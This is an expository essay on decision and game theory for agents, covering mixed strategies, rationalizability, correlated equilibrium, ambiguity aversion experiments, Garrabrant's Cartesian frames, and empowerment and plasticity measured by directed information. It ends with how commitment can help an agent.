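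Against any particular r, a mixture of guesses still earns only an average of what each guess earns, as in a fixed environment. When the placer uses door 2 a quarter of the time, both guesses are worth 0.75 and so is every mixture of them. But a mixture can *secure* more than the average of what each guess secures. Always guessing the same door secures 0, whichever door it is, while the mixture secures 0.75, because the placer can plan against the agent's probabilities but can't foresee the result of the agent's coin toss.

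Aumann accepts that a player in equilibrium randomises only to keep the others from deviating, and gains nothing from it directly. But he finds it hard to believe that serious people settle important decisions with a coin, and he credits the game theorist John Harsanyi with a way around this. In Harsanyi's version of the game, each player has a slight private liking for one of the doors, just enough to break a tie, and thinks the other equally likely to lean either way. If both follow their own leaning, each faces even odds, just as if the other had tossed a coin, and has no reason to do anything else.

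Aumann drops even the private leanings. In his view, each player knows what they will do, and the 1/2 describes the other player's uncertainty about it. The agent then needs a coin only if the placer might be able to work out its choice.

### The dispute over whether game theory is needed

The minimax argument covers only zero-sum games, and even there it may be too cautious. If the agent has good reason to think that this placer favours door 2, it can do better than 0.5 by guessing door 2 every time. Kadane and Larkey (1982), in *Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, propose that players should always reason this way, putting a probability on each of the opponent's moves and maximising expected utility, as they would with the weather. This treats the opponent as a fixed environment, so an agent that believes r = 0.6 guesses door 2 and expects to win 0.6. It then matters much less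 whether the game is zero-sum or how many players it has, and more whether it is repeated, presumably because repetition gives the agent evidence about its opponent.

According to *Prediction, Bayesian Deliberation and Correlated Equilibrium*, Kadane and Larkey hold that no standard of Bayesian rationality determines how a player should arrive at the 0.6. Whether the opponent is rational, and whether the opponent thinks the agent is, are empirical questions, which Kadane and Larkey would have the agent use psychology to answer.

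Harsanyi (1982), in *Comment—Subjective Probability and the Theory of Games*, replies that this discards important information, namely that the players are rational and expect each other to be. An agent that thinks the prize is probably behind door 2 should be able to explain why a placer who wants the guess to fail would put it there. He adds that the theory can help players form reasonable expectations even when they don't expect complete rationality from each other.

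Spohn agrees with Kadane and Larkey that maximising expected utility is the only rule a player needs, but he thinks game theory still has its own subject matter. It begins when an agent stops treating other people like traffic and supposes that they too maximise expected utility. This makes game theory a special case of decision theory. Spohn also finds a gap in a popular argument for equilibrium. According to the argument, if a publicly known theory recommends one choice to each player, everyone can predict everyone else, so the recommendations must form an equilibrium, or someone would have a reason to ignore them. Spohn points out that this only works if the theory picks out a single choice for each player, and reason might leave some players with several.

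The probabilities themselves are also a problem. Savage inferred them from a person's choices among bets, but Aumann and Drèze (2005), in *Assessing Strategic Risk*, object that a bet on an opponent's move may change that move. Suppose someone tries to measure the agent's belief about door 2 by offering it an extra 2 if the prize is there. A placer who wants to keep the agent's total winnings down will now always use door 1, where the agent can win at most 1. Hiding the bet from the placer doesn't really help, because her choice may then depend on whether she suspects one.

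Aumann and Drèze's solution uses only the strategies that the player actually has, together with lotteries that may skip the game and award one of its outcomes directly. They prove that a player with consistent preferences among these options behaves as if she were maximising expected utility under some probability distribution over the opponent's moves. More than one distribution may fit her preferences, but each option has the same expected utility under all of them. They concede that these preferences are hard to observe, since restricting a player to two options to see which she picks would change the game.

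So Kadane and Larkey seem to be right about the rule. They disagree with Harsanyi about which probabilities a reasonable agent can use in it, and that depends on how much the agent assumes about its opponent.

### Beliefs that mutual rationality allows

One natural assumption is that rationality is common knowledge, meaning that both players are rational, both know this, both know that they both know it, and so on without end. Bernheim's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior* and Pearce's *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, both published in 1984, independently worked out what follows from this assumption.

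*Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria* (Brandenburger and Dekel, 1987) defines rationalisable strategies for two players. A strategy is justifiable if it is optimal under some belief about what the other player will do. It is rationalisable if that belief gives positive probability only to strategies that are themselves justifiable, by beliefs that also meet this condition, and so on.

Bernheim illustrates the idea with a game in which player A picks a row and player B picks a column. A's payoff comes first in each cell.

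| | b1 | b2 | b3 | b4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a1 | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 | 0, 1 |
| a2 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 | 0, 1 |
| a3 | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 | 0, 1 |
| a4 | 0, 0 | 0, −2 | 0, 0 | 10, −1 |

B should never play b4, because tossing a coin between b1 and b3 does better on average in every row. A can work this out, and so has no reason to play a4, which pays 0 against everything except b4. No other strategy can be ruled out. A can justify a1 by expecting b3. B would play b3 if B expected a3, A would play a3 if A expected b1, and B would play b1 if B expected a1, which brings the reasoning back to where it started. These four strategies are therefore all rationalisable, although the game's only Nash equilibrium is a2 with b2, which pays each player 3. If the players use only those four strategies and are equally good at outguessing each other, they average 3.5 each.

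The two-door game involves a similar circle of reasoning. The agent guesses door 2 because it thinks the placer expects it to guess door 1, and it thinks she expects that because she thinks the agent expects the prize behind door 1, and so on. Any value of r is therefore an acceptable belief, including 0.6. In this game, at least, Harsanyi's information about mutual rationality gives Kadane and Larkey's agent no reason to change its mind.

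Bernheim reports a starker case, suggested by the economist Mark Machina. Two players each name a positive integer, and the lower number wins. The only sensible choice is 1, which can't lose. Yet every number is rationalisable, because 50 is a best response to 51, 51 is a best response to 52, and so on forever.

Players often do expect an equilibrium, for instance after agreeing on one beforehand, but Bernheim argues that such expectations come from psychology rather than logic. He uses the economist Thomas Schelling's example of two people who have to meet in New York without arranging a place. Two locals will probably choose Grand Central Station and two tourists the Empire State Building, but a local and a tourist who know each other's habits have no obvious place to go.

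An agent can also stop the regress at some finite depth, as Gmytrasiewicz's artificial agents do. Each has a model of the other agents, which may contain their models of it, and so on until the agent has no more information to add. Some of these models can treat another agent as a simple mechanism rather than a rational chooser. The agent solves the deepest model first and works back up to its own choice, which gives a definite answer even when a game has several equilibria. But the answer can depend heavily on the depth. If the agent thinks the placer expects it to guess door 1, it should guess door 2, but if it thinks the placer has anticipated this, it should guess door 1.

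### Types and shared priors

The agent may also be unsure what the placer wants, or whether she is paying attention. In 1967 Harsanyi introduced a way to include such doubts in the game by giving each player a type, which covers everything the player privately knows that bears on the choice, including beliefs about the other players. Each player knows their own type and assigns probabilities to everyone else's. A strategy then specifies an action for every type the player might have.

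Suppose that with probability 0.3 the placer is lazy and leaves the prize behind door 1, where she found it. Otherwise she is hostile. In equilibrium the agent still guesses each door half the time. The hostile type uses door 2 with probability 5/7, so the overall probability of door 2 is 0.7 × 5/7 = 1/2. This exactly offsets the lazy type's habit, so the agent gains nothing from knowing about it. But if the probability of laziness is 0.6, the hostile type can't offset it even by always using door 2. The agent should then always guess door 1, which wins with probability 0.6. An agent can thus be uncertain whether its environment is fixed or strategic, and here the chance that it is fixed helps the agent only if that chance is greater than 1/2.

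Aumann treats the players' own choices as part of the state of the world. Each state specifies everything that anyone might be uncertain about, including what every player does. Players have different information about the state, and each chooses the best action given what they know. Aumann also assumes a common prior, meaning that all the players would assign the same probabilities to the states before receiving any information. Any later disagreement therefore comes from having learned different things.

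Aumann proves that the players' actions then follow a correlated equilibrium. The easiest way to picture one is with a mediator who draws a combination of actions at random, from a distribution that everyone knows, and privately suggests to each player their own part of it. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by ignoring a suggestion while the others follow theirs. He uses the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other:

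| | Swerve | Go straight |
|---|---|---|
| Swerve | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Go straight | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

Suppose the mediator picks each of the three combinations without a crash with probability 1/3. A driver who hears "go straight" knows that the other will swerve, so she gets 7 by obeying and would get 6 by swerving. A driver who hears "swerve" thinks the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight, so she expects 4 from obeying and 3.5 from going straight. Both therefore obey, and each expects 5. In the Nash equilibrium where the drivers randomise independently, each swerves with probability 2/3 and expects only 4⅔.

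What the players happen to know can connect their choices in the same way, without a mediator. Bernheim had required each player to treat the opponents' choices as independent, because opponents can't influence one another. Aumann replies that if two opponents went to the same business school, a third player who doesn't know what the school teaches may reasonably expect them to act alike. This seems right, since two choices can be evidence about each other without either affecting the other. A Nash equilibrium requires more than Aumann assumes, because the players must also act as if they all held the same beliefs about what each player will do, and as if those beliefs were common knowledge.

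Whatever the agent believes, it must give at least one of the two doors a probability of 1/2 or more, so a rational agent always expects to win at least half the time. Likewise, a rational placer always expects the guess to fail at least half the time. If their priors differ, both can expect to win more than half the time. But if they share a prior, averaging over everything they might learn gives a single probability of a correct guess, which must be exactly 1/2 to meet both expectations. *Rational Expectations in Games* (Aumann and Drèze, 2008) shows that this holds for all two-player zero-sum games. With common knowledge of rationality and a common prior, a player can only expect the game's value.

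Without a common prior, the agent may be 90% sure that it will win while the placer is 90% sure that the agent will lose, and both can be rational. Aumann describes a zero-sum game in which optimal play gives one player 1 at the other's expense, yet both players can rationally expect to gain 3.

Aumann defends the common prior by arguing that probabilities, unlike tastes, are not personal. People can ask an expert for a probability, and two people who have always had the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. But he acknowledges that the common prior is the one part of his model that doesn't simply follow from the Bayesian approach. An agent can reject it without being inconsistent, so Kadane and Larkey can keep their position by rejecting it. Frahm (2016), in *Cognizance vs. Ignorance in Aumann's Model of Strategic Conflict*, disputes Aumann's conclusion more directly and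 argues that Bayesian rationality need not lead to correlated equilibrium.

### When decision analysis gives the same answer

An analyst may care less about the foundations of the two methods than about whether they lead to different choices. In *Exploring Relations Between Decision Analysis and Game Theory*, van Binsbergen and Marx (2007) compare the methods by drawing a decision tree for each player, with the other player's move shown as a chance event. The two trees are consistent if the probabilities in each match the choices found by solving the other.

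This works well when one player moves first and the other sees the move. In one example, two firms choose product designs in turn. The leader's payoff is listed first, and *a* is a number between 0 and 30.

| | Follower picks C | Follower picks D |
|---|---|---|
| Leader picks A | 10, 10 | 20, 20 |
| Leader picks B | 30, *a* | 10, 30 − *a* |

The follower answers A with D. It answers B with C if *a* is above 15 and with D if *a* is below 15. The leader should therefore choose B and earn 30 when *a* is above 15, and otherwise choose A and earn 20. Although *a* affects only the follower's profits, it changes the leader's best decision. A decision analyst can find the leader's best choice by solving the follower's tree first and copying the answers into the leader's tree. Van Binsbergen and Marx prove that this method reproduces any equilibrium in which neither player randomises, as long as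 the follower always has a single best reply.

They also prove that consistent trees exist for any Nash equilibrium of a two-player game with simultaneous moves, provided the trees allow randomising where the equilibrium needs it. The proofs start from a known equilibrium and fill in the probabilities to match, so they show that decision trees can express an equilibrium, but not how to find one.

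The difference is clearest in the inspection game, in which a firm decides whether to inspect a worker while the worker decides whether to shirk. Suppose the wage is 10, working costs the worker 4, inspecting costs the firm 2, and a worker who works produces output worth 20. The firm pays the wage unless it catches the worker shirking. The firm's payoff is listed first.

| | Worker shirks | Worker works |
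|---|---|---|
| Firm inspects | −2, 0 | 8, 6 |
| Firm doesn't inspect | −10, 10 | 10, 6 |

If the firm expects the worker to shirk with probability above 0.2, it should always inspect. The worker should then never shirk, in which case the firm should never inspect, and the worker should always shirk. Updating the two trees in turn repeats this cycle forever. In the only equilibrium, the worker shirks with probability 0.2 (the cost of inspection divided by the wage) and the firm inspects with probability 0.4 (the cost of working divided by the wage).

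If the cost of inspection falls to 1, an analyst who keeps the old estimate of 20% shirking will recommend inspecting every time. In the new equilibrium, the firm inspects as often as before and shirking falls to 10%. Van Binsbergen and Marx accept that the two methods really differ in simultaneous games like this one. If the firm could commit to an inspection rate that the worker sees, the game would become sequential again. A later section covers what the firm would gain.

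Van Binsbergen and Marx's paper replies to Cavusoglu and Raghunathan, who in 2004 compared decision analysis with game theory on a related problem. In that problem, a firm configures software to detect fraud and decides how often to investigate, and a user then decides whether to commit fraud. Cavusoglu and Raghunathan concluded that the firm would do better using game theory. Van Binsbergen and Marx answer that their decision analyst had a naive model of the user, and that an analyst who works out the user's response from the user's own decision tree can handle the problem too.

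They also correct the solution of the game itself. Suppose undetected fraud gains the user 1 and detection carries a penalty of 4. Fraud is unattractive when the probability of detection is above 1/4. Investigating costs money, so the firm wants the lowest probability above 1/4, but there isn't one. The equilibrium therefore has to be at exactly 1/4, where the user is indifferent but stays honest. If the user committed fraud even occasionally at that point, the firm would do better to investigate slightly more.

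### How people treat different opponents

Kadane and Larkey's agent has a definite probability for each of its opponent's moves, but real people may not. In experiments with a single decision maker, most people are ambiguity-averse, meaning that they avoid bets whose odds they don't know. For example, they would rather bet on an urn with a known mixture of coloured balls than on one with an unknown mixture. *Granny versus Game Theorist* (Eichberger, Kelsey and Schipper, 2006) tested whether people are similarly cautious about opponents who are hard to predict. The experiment had no urn or other chance device, so its results only compare opponents with each other, and the comparison with chance depends on the earlier studies.

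Fifty-four people in Bonn, nearly all students, took part in three groups of 18. One group played against both a grandmother and a professor of game theory, another played against the grandmother alone, and members of the third played against each other. The grandmother and the professor were real people who had recorded their choices in advance. The instructions described the grandmother as an 84-year-old who had raised eight children and had some trouble understanding the experiment. Everyone played twelve games with three actions each and learned no results until the end.

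In one of the games, the participant's action A paid 25 whatever the opponent did, while B paid 0 against one of the opponent's actions and 100 against the other two. The participant plays B in the game's only equilibrium in which neither player randomises. Someone who thinks the opponent is likely enough to choose the action that makes B pay 0 will prefer A.

In the group that faced both opponents, 72% thought the professor's behaviour was easier to guess. On a scale from 0 to 5, they rated their certainty at 3.3 on average for the professor and 1.6 for the grandmother. Their choices differed in the same direction, but less clearly. In the four games of the type just described, they chose the cautious action 36% of the time against the grandmother and 21% against the professor. In four games where each player's best action falls as the other's rises, the figures were 28% and 18%. Differences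 this large would arise by chance about one time in ten if the opponent had no effect. The gap was larger in four games with more than one equilibrium, at 55% against 33%, but the percentages reported for the grandmother in those games add up to more than 100, so at least one of them must be wrong.

The results from the other two groups support the idea less strongly. Participants who faced only the grandmother and those who faced fellow students were about equally certain of their opponent's behaviour, with averages of 2.6 and 2.7, and made similar choices. Only nine of the students who played each other had comparable roles, so this comparison could have missed a moderate difference. Eichberger and colleagues suspect that seeing the grandmother next to the professor changed how people judged her.

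They also varied the payoffs. A paid 25 in the first game described above and 97 in the last game of that type, while B's best payoff stayed at 100. People who faced both opponents clearly moved towards the cautious action when playing the grandmother, but the shift against the professor was too weak to distinguish from chance. Eichberger and colleagues count the overall pattern as support for ambiguity aversion. Ordinary expected utility also predicts such a shift, since someone who gives B a 90% chance of paying 100 should prefer it to a certain 25 but not to a certain 97. Only a player certain that the opponent would play the equilibrium would have no reason to switch.

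## What an agent can control and what it can observe

In the two-door example, the agent can guarantee itself an average payoff of 0.5, and a hostile placer can prevent it from averaging more. Those guarantees concern payoffs, but each side's options also limit what it can bring about, regardless of anyone's preferences. These limits are the same whether the environment is the weather or an opponent. One way to find them is to look for certainties in the outcome table. Another is to measure, in bits, how much actions and observations influence each other.

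### Ensuring and preventing

Garrabrant and colleagues call their outcome tables Cartesian frames. Garrabrant first developed the theory in a series of essays in 2020, beginning with *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*. The main example there is an agent that may or may not carry an umbrella on a day when it may or may not rain:

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | UR | US |
| No umbrella | NR | NS |

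The entries are possible worlds instead of utilities. UR is the world with an umbrella and rain, and NS is the one with no umbrella and sun. A property of the world is a set of possible worlds, so "it rains" is the set {UR, NR}. Four worlds give 16 properties, including two trivial ones: the empty set, which never holds, and the set of all four worlds, which always does.

An agent can ensure a property if some row of the table contains only entries with that property, and can prevent it if some row contains no entries with that property. The agent can control a property if it can do both.

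An agent controls an outcome, in the sense used here, if it has one option that ensures the outcome and another that prevents it. In this example the agent controls whether it carries an umbrella, but not whether it stays dry. Staying dry is the set {UR, US, NS}. The agent can ensure it by taking the umbrella, but no row prevents it, because on a sunny day the agent stays dry whatever it does.

Suppose the agent sees the weather before deciding. It then has two more options:

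| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Always take the umbrella | UR | US |
| Never take it | NR | NS |
| Take it only in rain | UR | NS |
| Take it only in sun | NR | US |

It can now also control whether its umbrella matches the weather (the set {UR, NS}), but it still cannot control the rain.

### Observing

The theory defines observation by which conditional policies the agent can choose, without mentioning senses or evidence. An agent can observe a property S if, for any two rows a and b, the table also has a row for the policy "if S holds, do a; otherwise do b". That row must give the same world as a wherever its result is in S, and the same world as b everywhere else.

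The agent that sees the weather can observe rain. For example, "if it rains, do what 'always' does; otherwise do what 'never' does" is the row "take it only in rain", and every other combination is in the table too. The agent that doesn't see the weather has no row for that policy, so it can't observe rain. Garrabrant's slides for a talk in October 2020 list the properties of each kind, and the totals are:

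| | Weather unseen | Weather seen |
|---|---|---|
| Properties the agent can ensure | 7 | 9 |
| Properties it can control | 2 | 4 |
| Properties it can observe | 2 | 4 |

The two observable properties in the middle column are the trivial ones. Seeing the weather adds rain and sun.

*Controllables and Observables, Revisited* (Garrabrant, 2020) gives another picture, in which an agent that can observe rain is equivalent to two agents, one who acts only on rainy days and one who acts only on sunny days. Each has two options, so their combined choices give the four rows of the larger table.

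### Why nothing is both controllable and observable

If the agent can observe S, then each column lies entirely inside S or entirely outside it, so the environment alone determines whether S holds. Suppose instead that some column contains both a world outside S, in row a, and a world inside S, in row b. Because the agent can observe S, the table must have a row for "if S holds, do a; otherwise do b". If that row's world in this column is inside S, it must be the same as a's, which is outside S. If it is outside S, it must be the same as b's, which is inside S. Both cases are contradictions, so no such column exists.

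If a property is controllable, one row lies entirely inside it and another entirely outside it, so every column contains both a world with the property and a world without it. An observable property never has such mixed columns. Therefore, if the table has at least one column, no property is both controllable and observable.

In the umbrella example, the impossible policy would be "if I am carrying an umbrella, leave it at home; otherwise carry it". The agent could not follow this policy however well it could see.

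A similar argument covers properties that the agent can ensure but perhaps not prevent. If the agent can both ensure and observe S, some row has a world in S in every column, and each column must then lie entirely inside S. This makes S inevitable, so the agent ensures it whichever option it chooses.

The reasoning doesn't work in reverse, since an agent can't always observe what it doesn't control. In the smaller umbrella table, the weather alone determines whether it rains, but the agent still can't observe the rain.

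Many properties are neither controllable nor observable. Suppose the agent plays the two-door game twice and learns after each guess where the prize was. It can neither control nor observe whether it wins the first round, because that depends on both the agent and the environment. It also can't observe where the first prize was, even though it finds out, because each row is a policy for the whole game, and no policy can make the first guess depend on something the agent learns afterwards.

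The difficulty disappears once the agent has fixed its first guess. Four of the eight distinct policies remain, and they differ only in how the second guess depends on the first result. Losing the other four lets the agent observe both where the first prize was and whether it won, so an agent can sometimes observe more when it has fewer options.

### Committing and assuming

Fixing the first guess is an example of what Garrabrant and colleagues call committing, which removes rows from the table. Their term for removing columns is assuming. They treat the agent after a commitment as a subagent of the original agent, because it faces the same environment with fewer options. Swapping a table's rows and columns turns committing into assuming and vice versa.

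Assuming can only add to what an agent can ensure. A row that lies inside a property still does so after some of its cells are removed, and a row that did not may now do so. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* illustrates this by adding a third column to the larger umbrella table, in which a meteor strikes before the agent is born. Every row has the same world, M, in that column. The agent then controls nothing, because it cannot prevent a property that includes M or ensure one that excludes it. Assuming that no meteor strikes restores all four controllable properties.

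That example also shows how strict the definitions are. The table has no probabilities, so a meteor that strikes once in a billion years removes control as completely as one expected tomorrow. Garrabrant and colleagues leave probability to later work.

The environment benefits in the same way from a commitment. It can "ensure" a property, in the technical sense, if some column lies entirely inside it. In the smaller umbrella table the environment can ensure rain, but it can't ensure UR, because that depends on the umbrella too. If the agent commits to the umbrella, only one row is left:

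| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | UR | US |

The weather alone now determines which world results. The environment can ensure 12 properties, up from 7, and these are all the sets that include UR or US. The agent can ensure only 4, down from 7, and no longer controls anything.

According to the definition, this agent can also observe all 16 properties, because it has only one option and "if S holds, do a; otherwise do b" always means doing the same thing. At the other extreme, an agent that chose both the umbrella and the weather would have four rows and one column. It would control all 14 non-trivial properties and observe none of them.

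*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* concedes that it seems bizarre to credit a powerless bystander with observing everything. Its defence is that, in a theory about choices, the closest thing to an input is whatever the agent can make its choices depend on. This is reasonable as a definition, but it means that an agent can "observe" something without knowing it. For example, an agent that commits to carrying an umbrella, and so has only one option left, counts as observing whether it rains, even if it can't see the sky.

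The agent's and the environment's powers also limit each other. Garrabrant notes that the environment can't prevent anything the agent can ensure. If a row lies entirely inside S, every column contains a world in S, so no choice by the environment can prevent S.

There can still be properties that neither side can settle. In one round of the two-door game, if neither side randomises, the agent can't ensure a win and the placer can't prevent one. If the placer sees the guess before hiding the prize, she gains the option "use the other door". That option's column contains only losses, so she can now prevent a win.

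Committing and assuming are formally symmetrical but differ in practice. An agent can make a commitment true by binding itself, whereas an assumption about the environment is true or false whatever the agent does. The driver choosing between the seaside road, the highway and the country road can ensure an outcome worth 6 by taking the country road. If she commits to avoiding that road, she will get no more than 5 if it is rainy or cloudy. If she instead assumes sun, the reduced table shows that she can ensure 7 by taking the seaside road, but she will get 1 there if it rains.

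A commitment gives the environment more control over the outcome, but doesn't by itself make the environment more likely to use that control. For example, the weather doesn't change because a driver has ruled out a road. But an opponent who sees the commitment may well change her plans, and a later section covers when that helps the agent.

### Measuring influence in bits

A light that responds to its switch 99% of the time is outside the agent's control in Garrabrant's sense, just like a light with no switch. To tell them apart, we need a measure of partial influence, which Abel and colleagues take from information theory.

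The entropy of a variable, written H, measures how uncertain it is. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a variable whose value is certain has an entropy of 0. The mutual information between X and Y, written I(X; Y), is the average amount by which learning X reduces the entropy of Y. A vertical bar means "given", so I(X; Y | Z) is the average reduction for someone who already knows Z.

Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which way influence runs. If a lever's position always matches a light, the lever may be setting the light, or someone may be moving the lever to follow the light. Directed information, which James Massey introduced in 1990, uses the order of events to separate the two. Suppose an interaction lasts n rounds, each with an action Aᵢ followed by an observation Oᵢ. The directed information from actions to observations is

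I(A → O) = Σ I(A₁…Aᵢ ; Oᵢ | O₁…Oᵢ₋₁), summing over i from 1 to n.

Each term is the amount that the actions so far reveal about the latest observation, beyond what the earlier observations already reveal. In the other direction,

I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁…Oᵢ₋₁ ; Aᵢ | A₁…Aᵢ₋₁), summing over i from 2 to n.

This sum starts at 2 because nothing comes before the agent's first action.

For a given agent and environment, I(A → O) is the agent's *empowerment* and I(O → A) is its *plasticity*. Abel and colleagues extend both to any window of time. They condition on what happened before the window so that an earlier common cause isn't mistaken for influence within it.

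"Empowerment" and "plasticity" can also refer to capacities. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the term "empowerment" in 2005 to mean the most information that an agent could send to a later observation through its choice of action sequence. Abel and colleagues similarly define the greatest empowerment that any agent in a given set could have in an environment, and the greatest plasticity that an agent could show across a given set of environments. The distinction between capacity and actual influence matters because an agent may not follow the policy that would give it the most influence.

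The environment receives the agent's actions as inputs and produces the agent's observations as outputs. Its empowerment is therefore I(O → A), which is the agent's plasticity, and the environment's plasticity is the agent's empowerment. This matters for design because an environment that does not respond to actions, such as the weather a forecaster predicts, leaves every agent with zero empowerment, however capable the agent is.

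Abel and colleagues apply the same idea to two poker players, Alice and Bob. Each player's actions are the other's observations, so Alice's plasticity is Bob's empowerment. If Alice has more chips, she has more possible bets, which raises both her potential empowerment and Bob's potential plasticity.

### The bound on their sum

Empowerment and plasticity add up to the mutual information between all the actions and all the observations:

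I(A → O) + I(O → A) = I(A; O).

Massey and Massey proved this conservation law in 2005 for complete sequences, and Abel and colleagues extend it to arbitrary windows. For complete sequences, a short proof is to write each term as a difference of entropies and add up:

- I(A → O) = H(O) − Σ H(Oᵢ | everything before it)
- I(O → A) = H(A) − Σ H(Aᵢ | everything before it)

The two sums on the right contain one term for each symbol in the joint process, conditioned on all earlier symbols, so together they add up to the entropy of the whole stream, H(A, O). The total is therefore H(A) + H(O) − H(A, O), a standard formula for I(A; O).

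Mutual information can't exceed the entropy of either variable. A sequence of n symbols, each with k possible values, has an entropy of at most n log₂ k bits. So if the windows of actions and observations are both n rounds long and each symbol has k possible values,

empowerment + plasticity ≤ n log₂ k.

For ten rounds with a two-position lever and a light that is on or off, the limit is 10 bits. If the two windows or sets of symbols differ in size, the smaller limit applies.

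Abel and colleagues give the length of a window from round a to round b as b − a, but a window that includes both ends has b − a + 1 rounds. The difference matters most for a window of a single round, where using b − a would make the limit 0. Yet an agent that sets a lever by tossing a coin has 1 bit of empowerment in that round if the lever always determines the light.

### The mouse and the light switches

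Abel and colleagues illustrate the tension with a mouse in a corridor of rooms. Each room has a light and a lever, and the mouse sees only the light in its own room. In the leftmost room, the lever does nothing and a fair coin flip sets the light. The lever becomes more reliable with each room to the right, and in the rightmost room the mouse fully controls the light. Plasticity is greatest in the leftmost room, where the mouse learns the most from the light, and empowerment is greatest in the rightmost room.

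A slightly simpler version makes it easy to put numbers on the rooms in between. Suppose the lever has an "on" and an "off" position. In the middle room, the light obeys the lever with probability 1/2 and otherwise follows a coin toss, so it matches the lever three quarters of the time. The long-run averages per round depend on how the mouse behaves:

| Mouse's policy in the middle room | Empowerment | Plasticity |
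|---|---|---|
| Sets the lever by a coin toss | 0.19 | 0 |
| Copies the last light half the time, otherwise tosses a coin | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Always copies the last light | 0 | 0.81 |

When the mouse tosses a coin to set the lever, the light has an entropy of 1 bit, and knowing the lever's position reduces this to 0.81. The difference of 0.19 is the mouse's empowerment. When the mouse always copies the last light, the earlier lights already determine the lever's position, so learning it adds no information and empowerment is 0. Each action still reveals the previous light, which has 0.81 bits of uncertainty even when the lever's position at the time is known.

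All three totals are below the limit of 1 bit per round, and they are not equal. When a mouse goes from copying half the time to always copying, it gains 0.67 bits of plasticity and loses only 0.14 bits of empowerment. Changing the policy also changes I(A; O), so the conservation law doesn't mean that a fixed amount of influence is divided between plasticity and empowerment. Only an agent already at the limit must give up as much of one as it gains of the other. A coin-tossing mouse at the right-hand end is at the limit, with 1 bit of empowerment per round and no plasticity, and so is a copying mouse at the left-hand end, with 1 bit of plasticity and no empowerment.

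In the outcome table's terms, the mouse can neither control nor observe the middle room's light. The lever may fail, so no policy ensures that the light is on, but it may also work, so the environment alone doesn't determine whether the light is on. The two theories agree that an agent can't fully dictate the same thing that it fully responds to. Only the measure in bits distinguishes degrees of influence.

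### What the measures leave out

The bound applies only when plasticity and empowerment are measured over the same window of actions and the same window of observations. A mouse could spend ten rounds copying the light at the left-hand end and the next ten setting it at the right-hand end. It would have nearly 10 bits of plasticity in the first ten rounds and 10 bits of empowerment in the next ten. Abel and colleagues accept that agents may alternate between such phases.

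In a deterministic environment, every agent has zero plasticity. The agent's past actions determine its past observations, so the observations add no information beyond those actions, and every term in the sum for plasticity is 0. Oddly, this means that an agent has zero plasticity against tit-for-tat, which is deterministic, even if it studies tit-for-tat's replies, works out the rule and changes its play.

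Abel and colleagues answer that a deterministic environment couldn't have turned out otherwise, which leaves the agent nothing to respond to. They also suggest measuring how observations affect the agent's memory or internal state, rather than its actions. An agent that remembers only its last five observations may find a deterministic environment unpredictable.

Plasticity also depends on whether it is calculated with the true environment or the agent's beliefs about it. Suppose one placer always puts the prize behind door 1, another always puts it behind door 2, and the agent thinks the two placers are equally likely. The agent guesses door 1 in the first round and then goes wherever it saw the prize. It has zero plasticity against either placer, but 1 bit in the averaged environment that represents its uncertainty, because there the first observation determines its second guess.

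Abel and colleagues speculate that a system with inputs and outputs is an agent exactly when its plasticity and empowerment are both above zero. This seems plausible only if both are capacities, measured over a wide enough range of policies and environments. Otherwise, a chess player would stop being an agent whenever their opponent was a deterministic program.

Empowerment and plasticity don't measure how often an agent succeeds. Suppose there are two doors, and the prize always goes behind the one the agent did not guess last time. The agent can win nearly every round by switching doors each time, but its guesses and the prize's location are then completely predictable, so its empowerment and plasticity are both 0. If it chooses by tossing a coin instead, it has one bit of empowerment per round, because its guess determines where the prize goes next, but it wins only half the time.

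High plasticity need not involve learning either. The mouse that always copies the last light never changes its rule. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) therefore recommends reporting plasticity alongside a separate measure of how much the agent changes internally, such as the size of its parameter updates.

In *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity*, Lucas and Precup (2026) study an agent whose only goal is plasticity. They adapt the Bellman equation so that the reward at each step is the information the new state gives about the agent's next action. This only approximates directed information, since policies that are equally good by their equation can differ in total plasticity.

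A test of the method used a small environment with two states and two actions, where only one state gave the agent much control. The agent settled on a fixed action for each state, which gave it about 0.92 bits of plasticity, out of a possible 1, and no empowerment. The policy with the most empowerment chose actions at random in both states, with even odds in one and odds of 2 to 1 in the other.

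In a larger test, on a grid of 35 squares, the agent could cross a bridge into either of two rooms. It could move freely in one, but in the other every action sent it to a random square. The agent that maximised plasticity headed for the random room, where its actions had no effect on where it went but each new square gave it something unpredictable to react to.

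## When having fewer options or less information helps

Extra options and free information can't hurt an agent in a fixed environment. But an opponent may notice that the agent has gained them and respond in a way that leaves the agent worse off than it would have been without them.

### The Top-Bottom game

In this game the agent picks Top or Bottom while the other side picks Left or Right. The agent's payoff comes first in each cell.

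| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

Whatever the other side does, Top gives the agent 1 more than Bottom. The other side does best by playing Left if the agent plays Top, and Right if the agent plays Bottom. It can work out that the agent will play Top, so it plays Left and the agent gets 2. Top and Left is the only equilibrium.

If the agent can no longer play Top and the other side knows this, the other side plays Right and the agent gets 3. The proof that extra options never hurt doesn't apply here, because it assumed that the columns keep their probabilities when the agent gains or loses a row. Deleting Top lowers the agent's payoff by 1 in either column, but it also moves the other side from Left to Right, which raises the agent's payoff by 2.

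### Schelling and Stackelberg on commitment

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Thomas Schelling argued that a bargainer can gain power by losing the freedom to give way. One of his examples is a buyer who wants to pay $16,000 for a house that is worth $20,000 to him. The seller has no reason to believe him if he says $16,000 is his limit, so the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in all, so he would refuse it. A seller who prefers $16,000 to no sale should accept.

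The buyer never pays the forfeit, but it changes what he would do if the seller held out. A forfeit would also work in the Top-Bottom game. If the agent had to pay 1.5 for playing Top, Top would yield only 0.5 or 2.5, and Bottom would be the better choice in both columns. The other side would then play Right, and the agent would get 3 without paying the forfeit.

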